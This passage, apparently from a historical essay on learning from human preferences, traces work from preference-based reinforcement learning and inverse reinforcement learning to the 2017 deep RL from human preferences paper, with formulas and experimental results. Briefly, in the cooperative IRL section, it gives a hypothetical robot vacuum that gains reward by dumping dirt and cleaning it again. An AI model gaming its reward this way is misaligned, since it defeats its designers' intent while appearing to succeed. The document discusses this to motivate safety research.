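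Their model is a more general version of Ramachandran and Amir's. It uses the same exponential rule for the demonstrator's actions, but the demonstrator's reliability is unknown, and the algorithm estimates it along with the reward. In random environments and mazes, the algorithm found policies that consistently scored higher on the demonstrator's true reward than the demonstrator's own policy did. Ng and Russell's algorithm and Ramachandran and Amir's generally failed to improve on the demonstrator. But all the demonstrators were simulated with the exponential rule, so the new method had the advantage of a correct model.

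By 2011, researchers had written that IRL and preference elicitation were the same kind of problem. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis cited Chu and Ghahramani's work on comparisons, but they didn't combine comparisons with demonstrations.

### Robots that nobody could demonstrate for

The other 2011 group worked on swarms of small robots. A designer may know what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and so can neither demonstrate the behaviour nor write a reward for it. Simulating a whole swarm accurately also takes a lot of computation. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) therefore have the robot demonstrate a policy to an expert, who ranks the result against earlier attempts. The algorithm fits a score to the rankings and searches for a policy with a high score, which the robot tries next.

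They wrote that the method can be seen as a variant of inverse optimal control (an older name for IRL) in which the robot gives the demonstrations and the expert only judges them "better" or "worse".

The algorithm needed some description of behaviour to score. Akrour and colleagues didn't want to use features such as the distance to the target, which a real robot might not be able to measure. They grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each attempt by the share of time it spent in each cluster. The score is a weighted sum of these shares. To fit the weights, they used a ranking support vector machine, which minimises

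½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − w·(μ_better − μ_worse)).

The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets how much the violations count. The loss for each pair falls linearly as the better attempt's lead grows, and is zero once the lead reaches 1.

| Lead of the preferred attempt | Ranking SVM loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.02 |

Both losses push the scores in the same direction. But the logistic loss comes from a model of how likely the person is to choose each option. The ranking loss instead requires a margin between the scores, as maximum-margin planning does, and doesn't predict how often an expert will disagree with the scores.

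In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after the expert had ranked 39 attempts on average. Without a learned score, when the expert had to judge every candidate, the search needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned score made the search about ten times as efficient. These results depended on fitting the score to a description of the robot's behaviour. When Akrour and colleagues fitted it instead to the 121 weights of the robot's neural network, it learned very little, because a small change in the weights can completely change what the robot does. On a 4-by-4 grid, a search that looked only for new behaviour, without using the expert's rankings, found the goal sooner, after about 20 attempts instead of 30.

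### Asking about the attempt that might win

Their next paper, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), changed how the algorithm chooses which attempts to show the expert. In the maze, the algorithm had combined the current score with a bonus for novelty. *APRIL* replaced this with a rule from research on recommendation systems. For each possible new attempt, the rule compares it with the best attempt so far under every set of weights that agrees with the expert's answers, and averages the value of the better one across those sets.

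For example, suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and the best attempt so far is worth 5 under both. Attempt X would be worth 6 under both, while attempt Y would be worth 9 under one and 2 under the other. X has the higher average value, 6 against 5.5. But if the expert sees Y and dislikes it, the robot can go back to the old attempt, so showing Y is worth (9 + 5)/2, or 7. Showing X is worth only 6, so the rule picks Y.

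Averaging over all plausible weights is too slow for a complicated robot. The algorithm instead fits two ranking support vector machines, one assuming the expert preferred the new attempt and one assuming the expert rejected it. This approximation worked well in artificial tests, though random choices did relatively better as the number of dimensions grew from 10 to 100.

Akrour and colleagues compared their method with Abbeel and Ng's IRL algorithm on two problems, averaging over 101 runs. In the first, the policy set the dose of a cancer drug for 12 months, aiming for a small tumour and low toxicity at the end. IRL found the best policy by its second round, and their method matched it after 15. In the second, a car had to rock its way out of a valley. IRL took 7 rounds, and their method again took 15.

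Comparisons did worse than demonstrations in both cases, as we should expect, because IRL began with an expert's complete trajectory while the new method received one answer per round, "better" or "worse". Fifteen such answers were enough, even though they contain very little information. But no human expert took part. All the answers came from a formula, which applied its criterion without error.

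### Short clips

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used comparisons between pairs of short clips, so the person judging didn't have to watch whole attempts. Both clips in a pair began in the same situation. Most clips lasted 10 steps. Clips of a simulated bicycle lasted 300 steps, but this was only a few seconds of riding. Christiano and colleagues later based their way of asking for comparisons on this paper.

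The method doesn't learn a reward. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like it. For any candidate policy, let d₁ be the average distance between the first clip and what that policy would have done from the same start, and let d₂ be the same for the second clip. Distance here means the total difference in situations and actions, step by step. The probability that the expert picks the first clip is

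Φ( (d₂ − d₁) / σ ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the expert's random errors. Wilson and colleagues took this use of the normal curve from Chu and Ghahramani. The expert makes more mistakes when the clips are about equally close to the target. The algorithm starts from a prior that favours small parameters, draws a large sample of policies that fit the answers, and at the end uses the most probable one.

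The same sample helps to choose questions. One rule, query by disagreement, draws two policies from it and looks for a starting situation where they would behave very differently. The expert then sees what each would do. The other rule, expected belief change, generates many pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the policies' probabilities most. The second rule did slightly better on three of the four tasks but took about ten times as much computation.

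Choosing questions carefully helped much more in some tasks than in others. For the car in the valley, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Random pairs of policies often produced nearly identical clips, so the answers gave little information. For a two-link robot that had to swing itself into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough, which left little room for improvement. Choosing questions also made little difference for the bicycle, because the researchers had already done some of the selection by hand. They had limited the starting situations to those in which the bicycle was nearly upright, since no policy could save it in most of the others.

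The expert was again a program. It compared the clips with a target policy the researchers had designed, using the same distance measure that the learner assumed, and it made random errors. A person might prefer a clip because it ends well, even if it looks nothing like the target. The method cannot represent that preference because it does not take the purpose of the behaviour into account.

### A judge who makes mistakes

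The 2011 and 2012 papers by Akrour's group had no explicit model of the expert's errors. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2013) added one and also had a person judge a real robot. The task was to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. After each attempt, the person touched the robot's front sensors to mark the attempt as better than the robot's previous best, or the back sensors to mark it as worse. All five runs reached the goal after five answers. The researchers themselves were the judges, and in one run the judge's third answer was mistaken. The robot then treated "nothing in sight" as a desirable state, but it recovered one round later.

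The paper notes that researchers usually modelled a judge's errors with the normal curve or with the rule of Luce and Shepard, which for two options is the logistic curve. Akrour and colleagues used neither. If the first attempt is better by z, their model gives it a probability of

½ + z/(2δ)

when z is between −δ and δ, and certainty beyond that. On a graph this is a straight ramp between two flat lines. The width δ measures how unreliable the judge is. Since nobody knows it in advance, they averaged over all widths from 0 to some maximum M, which gives

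½ + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/|z|)).

With M = 1, the better attempt has a 67 per cent chance of being preferred when the gap is 0.1 and a 92 per cent chance when it is 0.5.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons for preferring the ramp. The formula is exact even when the judge's reliability is unknown, and M, the gap in utility above which the judge makes no mistakes, is easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the utility. But the model treats a mistake above that gap as impossible, so if a careless judge makes one, the algorithm permanently rules out the true utility. Under the normal and logistic curves, such a mistake is only very unlikely.

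The 2014 experiments needed few answers. Balancing a pole on a cart took 2 answers and riding a bicycle took 15, while Wilson and colleagues had needed about 15 and 20 for the same tasks. A task on a 25-state grid took 30. The humanoid robot Nao learned to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, after 10 answers in a version with 13 states and 24 answers in a version with 20 states.

The comparison with Wilson and colleagues is less impressive for the bicycle than it looks, because it is based on the number of questions rather than viewing time. Twenty pairs of 300-step clips total 12,000 steps, while a single successful ride in the later experiment lasted 30,000 steps.

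In the grid experiment, a simulated judge made more mistakes when the algorithm underestimated the judge's reliability, even though the judge itself hadn't changed. The underestimate makes the algorithm learn slowly, so it keeps showing the judge poor attempts, which are hard to tell apart. The judge then makes more errors, which slows the learning further. A judge's error rate therefore depends on the pairs it compares as well as on the judge itself.

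### Ratings as the rival

Other researchers thought people could simply rate the behaviour. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a person gives positive or negative signals as the agent acts. The algorithm learns to predict the signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted signal. People take a moment to react, so the algorithm spreads each signal over the last few actions.

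Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered its consequences, so the agent doesn't add up predicted future signals. This makes learning fast, but the trainer has to know which actions are good at each step, whereas a judge who compares finished attempts only needs to recognise a better result. Ratings also bring back the problem of a shifting scale, since a trainer may become harder to please as the agent improves.

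Two papers on dialogue systems combined ratings with IRL. In 2012, Hiroaki Sugiyama, Toyomi Meguro and Yasuhiro Minami pointed out that ordinary IRL treats all its example conversations as equally good. They had people rate the conversations, turned the ratings into pairwise preferences, and estimated a reward from the pairs. *Score-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Layla El Asri and colleagues including Pietquin and Piot, used numerical scores directly. An expert scores each whole conversation, and least-squares regression finds a reward whose total over the conversation is close to that score. This method can use conversations, good or bad, recorded from a system already in service, without anyone producing new demonstrations.

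### Ng and Russell's program, with pairs

By 2016, learning from preferences could be described as IRL with a few terms changed. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) called their first step "preference-based inverse reinforcement learning". They argued that a demonstration is already a set of comparisons, because IRL assumes that the expert's trajectory is better than most unseen trajectories. By contrast, when a person compares two trajectories, both are known.

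One version of their method adapts Ng and Russell's linear program, replacing the expert's policy with the preferred trajectory in each pair and the alternative policies with the rejected one. Unlike the original, this version doesn't need a model of the environment, because it can add up the features of each recorded trajectory directly.

The other version is Bayesian. Given n comparisons, it multiplies together one factor for each:

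((n − 1)/n) × step(d) + (1/n) × σ(m·d).

Here d is the preferred trajectory's reward minus the other trajectory's, under the candidate reward, and the step function is 1 if d is positive and 0 otherwise. The parameter m sets the steepness of the logistic curve. With ten comparisons, a candidate reward that agrees with an answer gets a factor between 0.95 and 1, and one that disagrees gets at most 0.05. The logistic curve mainly serves to favour wider margins among rewards that agree with the same answers.

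Wirth and colleagues limited the KL divergence between each new policy and the previous one, as guided cost learning also did, so that the policy would become less random only gradually and its trajectories would stay varied enough to be worth comparing. Each round produced ten new trajectories, and the simulated expert usually answered only one question. On the two-link robot, the median return after 15 rounds was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz.

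The linear program performed well on all four tasks and took less than a tenth of a second to solve, while the Bayesian version took 80 to 150 seconds. Wirth and colleagues also concluded that elaborate ways of choosing what to try next might be unnecessary if the policy stays random enough for long enough. This goes against the emphasis of the 2012 papers, but the tests don't settle the matter, because the new method still asked about the trajectories it expected to be best, and nobody ran it with and without a rule like Wilson's.

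### Which curve they used

Researchers differed in what they asked people to compare, what they learned from the answers, and how they turned scores into choices.

| Work | What people or programs judged | What the algorithm learned | Link function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro, 1989 | Two backgammon positions | A score for positions | Logistic |
| RankNet, 2005 | Two web pages | A score for pages | Logistic |
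| Chu and Ghahramani, 2005 | Two items | A value for items | Normal |
| Da Silva and colleagues, 2006 | Average features of two policies | Reward weights | None: the better policy always wins |
| Brochu and colleagues, 2007 | Two images | A value for software settings | Normal |
| TAMER, 2009 | Single actions, by rating | A prediction of the ratings | None: direct ratings |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2011 | Actions in the same situation | An order of actions | None: label ranking |
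| Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011 | Nothing: demonstrations | A reward | Exponential rule over actions |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 and 2012 | Whole attempts | A score for behaviour | None: margin loss |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Two short clips | A policy | Normal |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2013 and 2014 | Whole attempts | A utility for behaviour | Straight ramp |
| El Asri and colleagues, 2016 | Whole conversations, by score | A reward | None: least squares |
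| Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Whole trajectories | A reward | Step with a small logistic term, or none in the linear program |

None of the reinforcement learning methods in the table fits comparisons with the plain logistic curve. The researchers knew about the curve, since Akrour's group named the Luce-Shepard rule as one of the two usual choices but picked something else for convenience. The two systems that did use it ranked backgammon positions and web pages. By 2012, preference-based reinforcement learning thus used the same loop as RLHF, and search engines used the same loss function, but the two fields had developed largely separately.

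## 2014 to 2018: inverse reinforcement learning as a plan for learning human values

Until the mid-2010s, researchers mostly used IRL to teach a machine one skill at a time, such as driving or putting a plate in a rack. Some people who worried about advanced AI then took it up as a way for machines to learn what people value in general. In a 2017 essay on the pitfalls of this plan, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans name Stuart Russell as its most notable advocate.

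Russell co-wrote the most formal statement of the plan, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). It opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we want. People are bad at stating such purposes. If a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt, the robot can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that converge on the right purpose as they go along, rather than give them a specific one.

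IRL seemed suited to learning human values because almost any record of human behaviour might serve as evidence. Steinhardt and Evans mention videos, history books and Facebook's logs.

### A game of paperclips and staples

In the simplest version of the plan, a robot watches a person, infers the person's reward and acts to maximize it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults with this plan. First, a robot that adopted its owner's reward for drinking coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of for its owner. Second, standard IRL assumes that people behave as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

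Their alternative, cooperative IRL, is a game between a human and a robot. Both players see the same situation and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that describes what the human values. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without any separate incentive. Such games are now also called "assistance games", for example in an interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021).

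The paper uses a small example to prove that acting like an expert can be a mistake. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes the human is acting this way learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more. The combined total is 92(1 − θ) if the human starts with two staples, 92θ with two paperclips, and 51 with one of each. One of each is therefore best whenever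 θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, while an expert acting alone would choose it only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a human steered a robot around a grid for half of each run. The robot inferred the reward with maximum entropy IRL and then acted alone from a random starting point. An expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about other spots. A teacher also visited other good spots. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot lost less of the true reward after watching the teacher, whether the reward had 3 features or 10. The teacher had a big advantage over an ordinary user because its demonstrations were designed for the kind of algorithm the robot was running.

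A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and if it expected perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same path, so it could not tell them apart.

These games were slow to solve at first. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that the human already knows θ to cut the complexity by an exponential factor. Its method also works when the human is not perfectly rational. But the robot still needs some model of how a person's values lead to actions, and critics of the plan doubted that anyone could supply one.

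### The easy problem

In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano assumed unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, leaving only the task of extracting from the table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He thought that even this simplified problem was wide open.

A perfect model of a person also predicts the person's mistakes, so a machine that follows it can only imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Ordinary machine learning can't identify them, because it picks the model that predicts behaviour best, and a mistake can be as predictable as a preference. Christiano therefore called the error model, which describes how people's behaviour departs from their preferences, "the main affair" in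 IRL. Most researchers were using very simple error models, such as Boltzmann-rational choice.

Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational. He objected to using IRL for decisions such as how to design a city or run a company.

### Donuts and deadlines

An obvious response is to build better error models. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one that allows for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today (valued at 100) to $110 tomorrow (55), but prefers $110 in 31 days (3.44) to $100 in 30 days (3.23). They will therefore plan to wait for the $110 and then change their mind on day 30.

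In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that allows only for random error has to attribute both routes to noise or odd tastes. Their program calculates which combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise make the observed route likely. Given three trips by one person, two ending at the donut shop and one at the cafe, it calculated a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the cafe, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

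Evans and colleagues then asked people to make the same inferences. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this is hardly distinguishable from an even split. Their other experiments are more convincing. In one, 120 people rated explanations for single trips by someone known to like the cafe, and gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. People without background information more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The program ranked the same three explanations highest.

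Steinhardt and Evans show how wrong the inference can be when the model leaves out a bias that the person has. In their example, someone has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last day. A rational person would write it on day one or never, so after six idle days the standard model gives a very high probability that this person doesn't care about the paper. Once the person writes it, the whole sequence fits the model only as noise, and the probability returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that the person doesn't care.

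A model can predict someone's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what they value. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model with the correct goal and a few small errors elsewhere could easily do worse. Steinhardt and Evans also describe a smoker who would keep smoking in almost any circumstances. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour very well, and a standard IRL algorithm would infer it however much data it had on what he does, but people who know about addiction may still reject it. Steinhardt and Evans nevertheless considered IRL promising overall.

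### Values and their opposites

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this doubt as a theorem. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward into a policy. The observer knows the person's whole policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

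Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Watching a perfect expert in more environments reduces the ambiguity, but this may not help when the planner is unknown, because it could be irrational in a different way in each environment.

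Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and found that three absurd pairs are among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
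| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does the worst thing |

The proof starts from any planner-reward pair that explains the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward generates the policy π, and a few extra lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. None of the three can therefore be much longer than the simplest pair that explains the behaviour.

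A similar trick works on the correct explanation. If we replace R with −R, and replace the planner with one that reverses the sign of the reward before planning, the two minus signs cancel and the behaviour is the same. The program is barely longer, so we can't tell what someone wants from the exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of a person is much more complicated than the absurd ones. One reason they give is that human biases are full of arbitrary detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, but it does require a reasonable programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the correct answer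 was the shortest.

People regularly infer each other's wishes, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The paper calls these *normative assumptions*, and they include beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An AI system would need some of them too.

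The theorem also applies to comparisons, because choosing between answers is a kind of behaviour. A judge who picks one answer over another may like it better, or may always pick the answer they like less. Every method in the Bradley-Terry tradition assumes that judges don't do the latter. This assumption seems safe, but no set of comparisons could confirm it.

### How wrong the model can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which errors in the assumed model are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true one in the same environment. Errors in the Boltzmann-rational model are harmless in this sense if the person's most frequent action in each situation is an optimal one, however their mistakes are distributed. For example, if an expert moves to the better state nine times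 in ten, the inferred reward will still favor that state even if the model uses the wrong value of α or is wrong about why the expert sometimes errs.

This covers many human errors, but not the cases that worried Evans and Steinhardt, in which the smoker and the donut eater choose the wrong action most often. Skalse and Abate found that assuming the wrong discount factor can also lead to a wrong inference. A reward that gives the right best policy in one environment can give the wrong one in another, as when a toll makes the size of a gap matter.

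*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) argues that observers can learn more about people's preferences when those people choose between two options without knowing all the facts. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of disease is above 20 per cent. If the doctor is weighing the two mistakes correctly, missing a case must be four times as bad as treating a healthy person. If every test result were nearly certain, almost any threshold would lead to the same decisions, so an observer would learn little about the doctor's priorities. The paper proves that uncertain decisions can reveal the exact trade-off even when the decision-maker is not optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any such result must assume something about how people decide.

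### What Christiano wrote before June 2017

Christiano proposed instead that people judge a machine's actions, so that the machine doesn't have to infer their goals. *Approval directed agents*, one of a series of essays on the website Arbital, describes an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action and picks the one with the highest expected rating.

Christiano's essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, part by part, with Christiano's own proposal for imitating people, to show how similar they are. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano argued for agents that seek people's approval, partly because of doubts about IRL. Christiano wrote that IRL still needed a lot of work before it could scale to very intelligent agents, and was "not optimistic" about finding the right answer soon. An agent that seeks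 approval could still use IRL when it helped, and could depart from the inferred goal when it expected people to object. Christiano recognised that people may struggle to judge an agent much smarter than they are, and suggested having another AI system help them.

The reasons for using comparisons were more practical. *Efficient feedback* discusses a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Training it on a database of human answers gives no credit for a good answer that nobody wrote. Having people score its answers avoids this but takes a lot of human work, because the answers keep changing as the system learns. Christiano proposed training an evaluator alongside the system to predict the scores. The evaluator could also compare answers, so people would not have to adjust their scores as the system improved.

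In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano imagined being the rater and found that giving an absolute score "feels really hard", while comparing two options felt much easier. The essay suggests learning to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer and using the predictor to train the system. Christiano considered this the most important application of the idea. The method is very close to RLHF but doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. Instead, the essay treats comparisons as a game in which an output gains when it beats another and loses when it is beaten. The game allows for circular preferences like Tversky's, which a set of scores can't represent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the solution is to produce each output a third of the time.

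Arbital's copies of these essays are undated, but the essays very probably came before the 2017 paper, because *How common is imitation?*, from the same series, is dated February 2016, and *Optimizing with comparisons* describes its method as something researchers "could already implement". *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, the index to the series, lists these essays with the goal inference essay and acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which also supported the cooperative IRL paper and the work of Evans and colleagues.

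This is good evidence that doubts about IRL contributed to Christiano's interest in learning from people's judgments. It is much weaker evidence that those doubts led to the use of comparisons, because the essays give other reasons. They recommend comparisons because they are easier to give than scores, and a learned evaluator because it saves human time. The essays also give only Christiano's views, and the 2017 paper had other authors. The published version of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem can't have influenced the paper, because it appeared six months later.

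## 2017: deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

In June 2017, Christiano and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a working system that learned from comparisons. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) announced it for DeepMind on 12 June in *Learning through human feedback*. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* presents the system as a step towards safe AI, because people who write a goal function by hand may get a complex goal slightly wrong or replace it with a simple proxy, and a system that pursues the result can behave dangerously.

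The paper's examples of hard-to-specify goals are cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, because nobody knows how to calculate a good reward for either from a robot's sensor readings. A person could reward the robot directly, as in TAMER, but deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for anyone to watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict people's judgments from a small number of examples, then used its predictions to score the rest of the practice.

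### Three processes at once

The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward predictor, and three processes that run at the same time without waiting for each other. In the first, the policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. The second process takes pairs of short clips from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person to compare while the policy keeps training. The third refits the reward predictor to the comparisons collected so far.

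The policy's reward therefore changes during training. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out well, because they wanted a method that could handle these changes. They noted that Ho and Ermon's imitation method had already used policy gradients successfully on a problem of this kind. For the simulated robots, they also increased the incentive to vary actions, since a policy that has settled on one behaviour may not try another that the reward now favours.

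People answered most often at the beginning. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from a policy that had not yet learned anything. After that, the rate of questions was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000),

where T is the number of time steps so far. The rate falls to half after 2 million steps and to a quarter after 6 million. The early answers give the policy a usable reward to start with, and the later ones correct the predictor when the policy reaches situations it had never produced before.

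### From clips to rewards

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose the left or right clip, call it a tie, or click "can't tell", in which case the program discarded the pair.

The reward predictor gives a number r to each time step, based on what the agent observes and does. The model adds up these numbers over each clip and assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 is

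P = e^(sum of r over clip 1) / (e^(sum of r over clip 1) + e^(sum of r over clip 2)).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. If the sums are 3 and 2, the probability is σ(1), or 0.731. The person never scores individual steps, so the network has to learn their rewards from comparisons of many clips. If people keep preferring clips in which an enemy ship blows up, whatever else those clips contain, the network learns to assign high rewards to the steps with explosions.

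The formula implies that a person almost never chooses the worse clip when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some mistakes however easy the question is, so they assumed a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random. The probability becomes

0.9 × σ(difference) + 0.05,

which is 0.708 for sums of 3 and 2, and can never go above 0.95 or below 0.05. The correction matters most when somebody presses the wrong key. Suppose the predictor puts one clip ahead by 10 and the person picks the other. Under the plain formula the loss for that pair is 10, and the network would have to distort its rewards considerably to reduce it. With the correction the loss is 3, which is also the most that any single answer can cost.

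A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal. RankNet treated ties the same way in 2005, but Christiano and colleagues don't cite it or the older statistical models that give ties a separate probability.

As with other Bradley-Terry scores, adding a constant to every predicted reward doesn't change the predicted preference between two clips of equal length. The researchers therefore shifted the predicted rewards to average zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread. If the agent could end an episode early, a positive constant would reward it for surviving as long as possible, and a negative one would reward it for dying quickly. The agent couldn't exploit this in these experiments because the researchers had removed early endings to avoid giving it information about the task. If a task stops whenever the robot falls over, the robot can learn that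 falling is bad without any human feedback.

The researchers also removed other hints by blacking out the score in every Atari game and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro. They dropped the usual penalty for large forces from the robot tasks, since a person watching a video can't see forces.

### Which clips to show

The reward predictor consisted of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program normalised their outputs and averaged them to get the reward. To choose which pairs to show the person, it drew ten times as many as it needed, had each network predict the person's answer, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

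Suppose the three networks give the first clip in a pair a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of being preferred. The average is 50 per cent, the same as if all three had predicted 50. But this pair is worth asking about, because the answer will show that at least one network is wrong. If all three had predicted 50, they would agree that the clips were about equally good, and the answer would probably be close to random. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation. They would have preferred to calculate how much each answer was likely to improve the result, as Akrour's group had tried to do.

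### Robots and Atari games

The first experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agent and used it afterwards to measure how well the agent had done. They also ran the system with a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with more true reward.

Eight of the tasks used simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper, a swimmer and an arm reaching for a dot. With 700 human comparisons per task, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. People took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers took less than an hour. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. With 1,400 simulated answers, the system did slightly better than when it trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this was because the learned reward also rewarded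 behaviour that usually leads to success. On the task with a four-legged "ant", human answers produced much better results than simulated ones, apparently because people were told to prefer an ant that was standing upright.

Seven Atari games were harder. The agent saw only the screen, and people made 5,500 comparisons per game. With simulated answers, it matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It also came close on Seaquest and Qbert, but learned more slowly. It never caught up on Breakout or Space Invaders, though it improved a lot on both. Human answers usually worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often did as well as 40 per cent fewer simulated answers. The researchers blamed the shortfall on mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and contractors working at uneven times, which gave some stages of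 the agent's learning too many answers and others too few.

When trained on human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But on Enduro, it did better with human answers than with the game's own score. That score goes up only when the car passes others, which an agent driving at random rarely manages, whereas people also rewarded the agent for getting closer to passing.

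The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps. The 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips shown to people covered at most 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55 per cent. The researchers estimated that one run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. Once labelling costs about as much as computing, reducing the number of questions further saves little money.

The results from human feedback are less certain than those from the simulated judge. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the simulated ones average three or five runs. One of the authors gave the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks, and an irregular curve on a third came from a contractor who did not keep to the schedule.

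The contractors also had a written guide to which behavior to prefer. For the hopper, they were to choose the robot that moved further to the right, using its height to break ties. For the Atari games, they first played for five minutes. These experiments therefore tested whether comparisons could convey a goal that had already been put into words. That is useful to test, because describing a goal in words is much easier than writing a reward function for it, but it is not the same as discovering what people want.

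### A backflip in 900 answers

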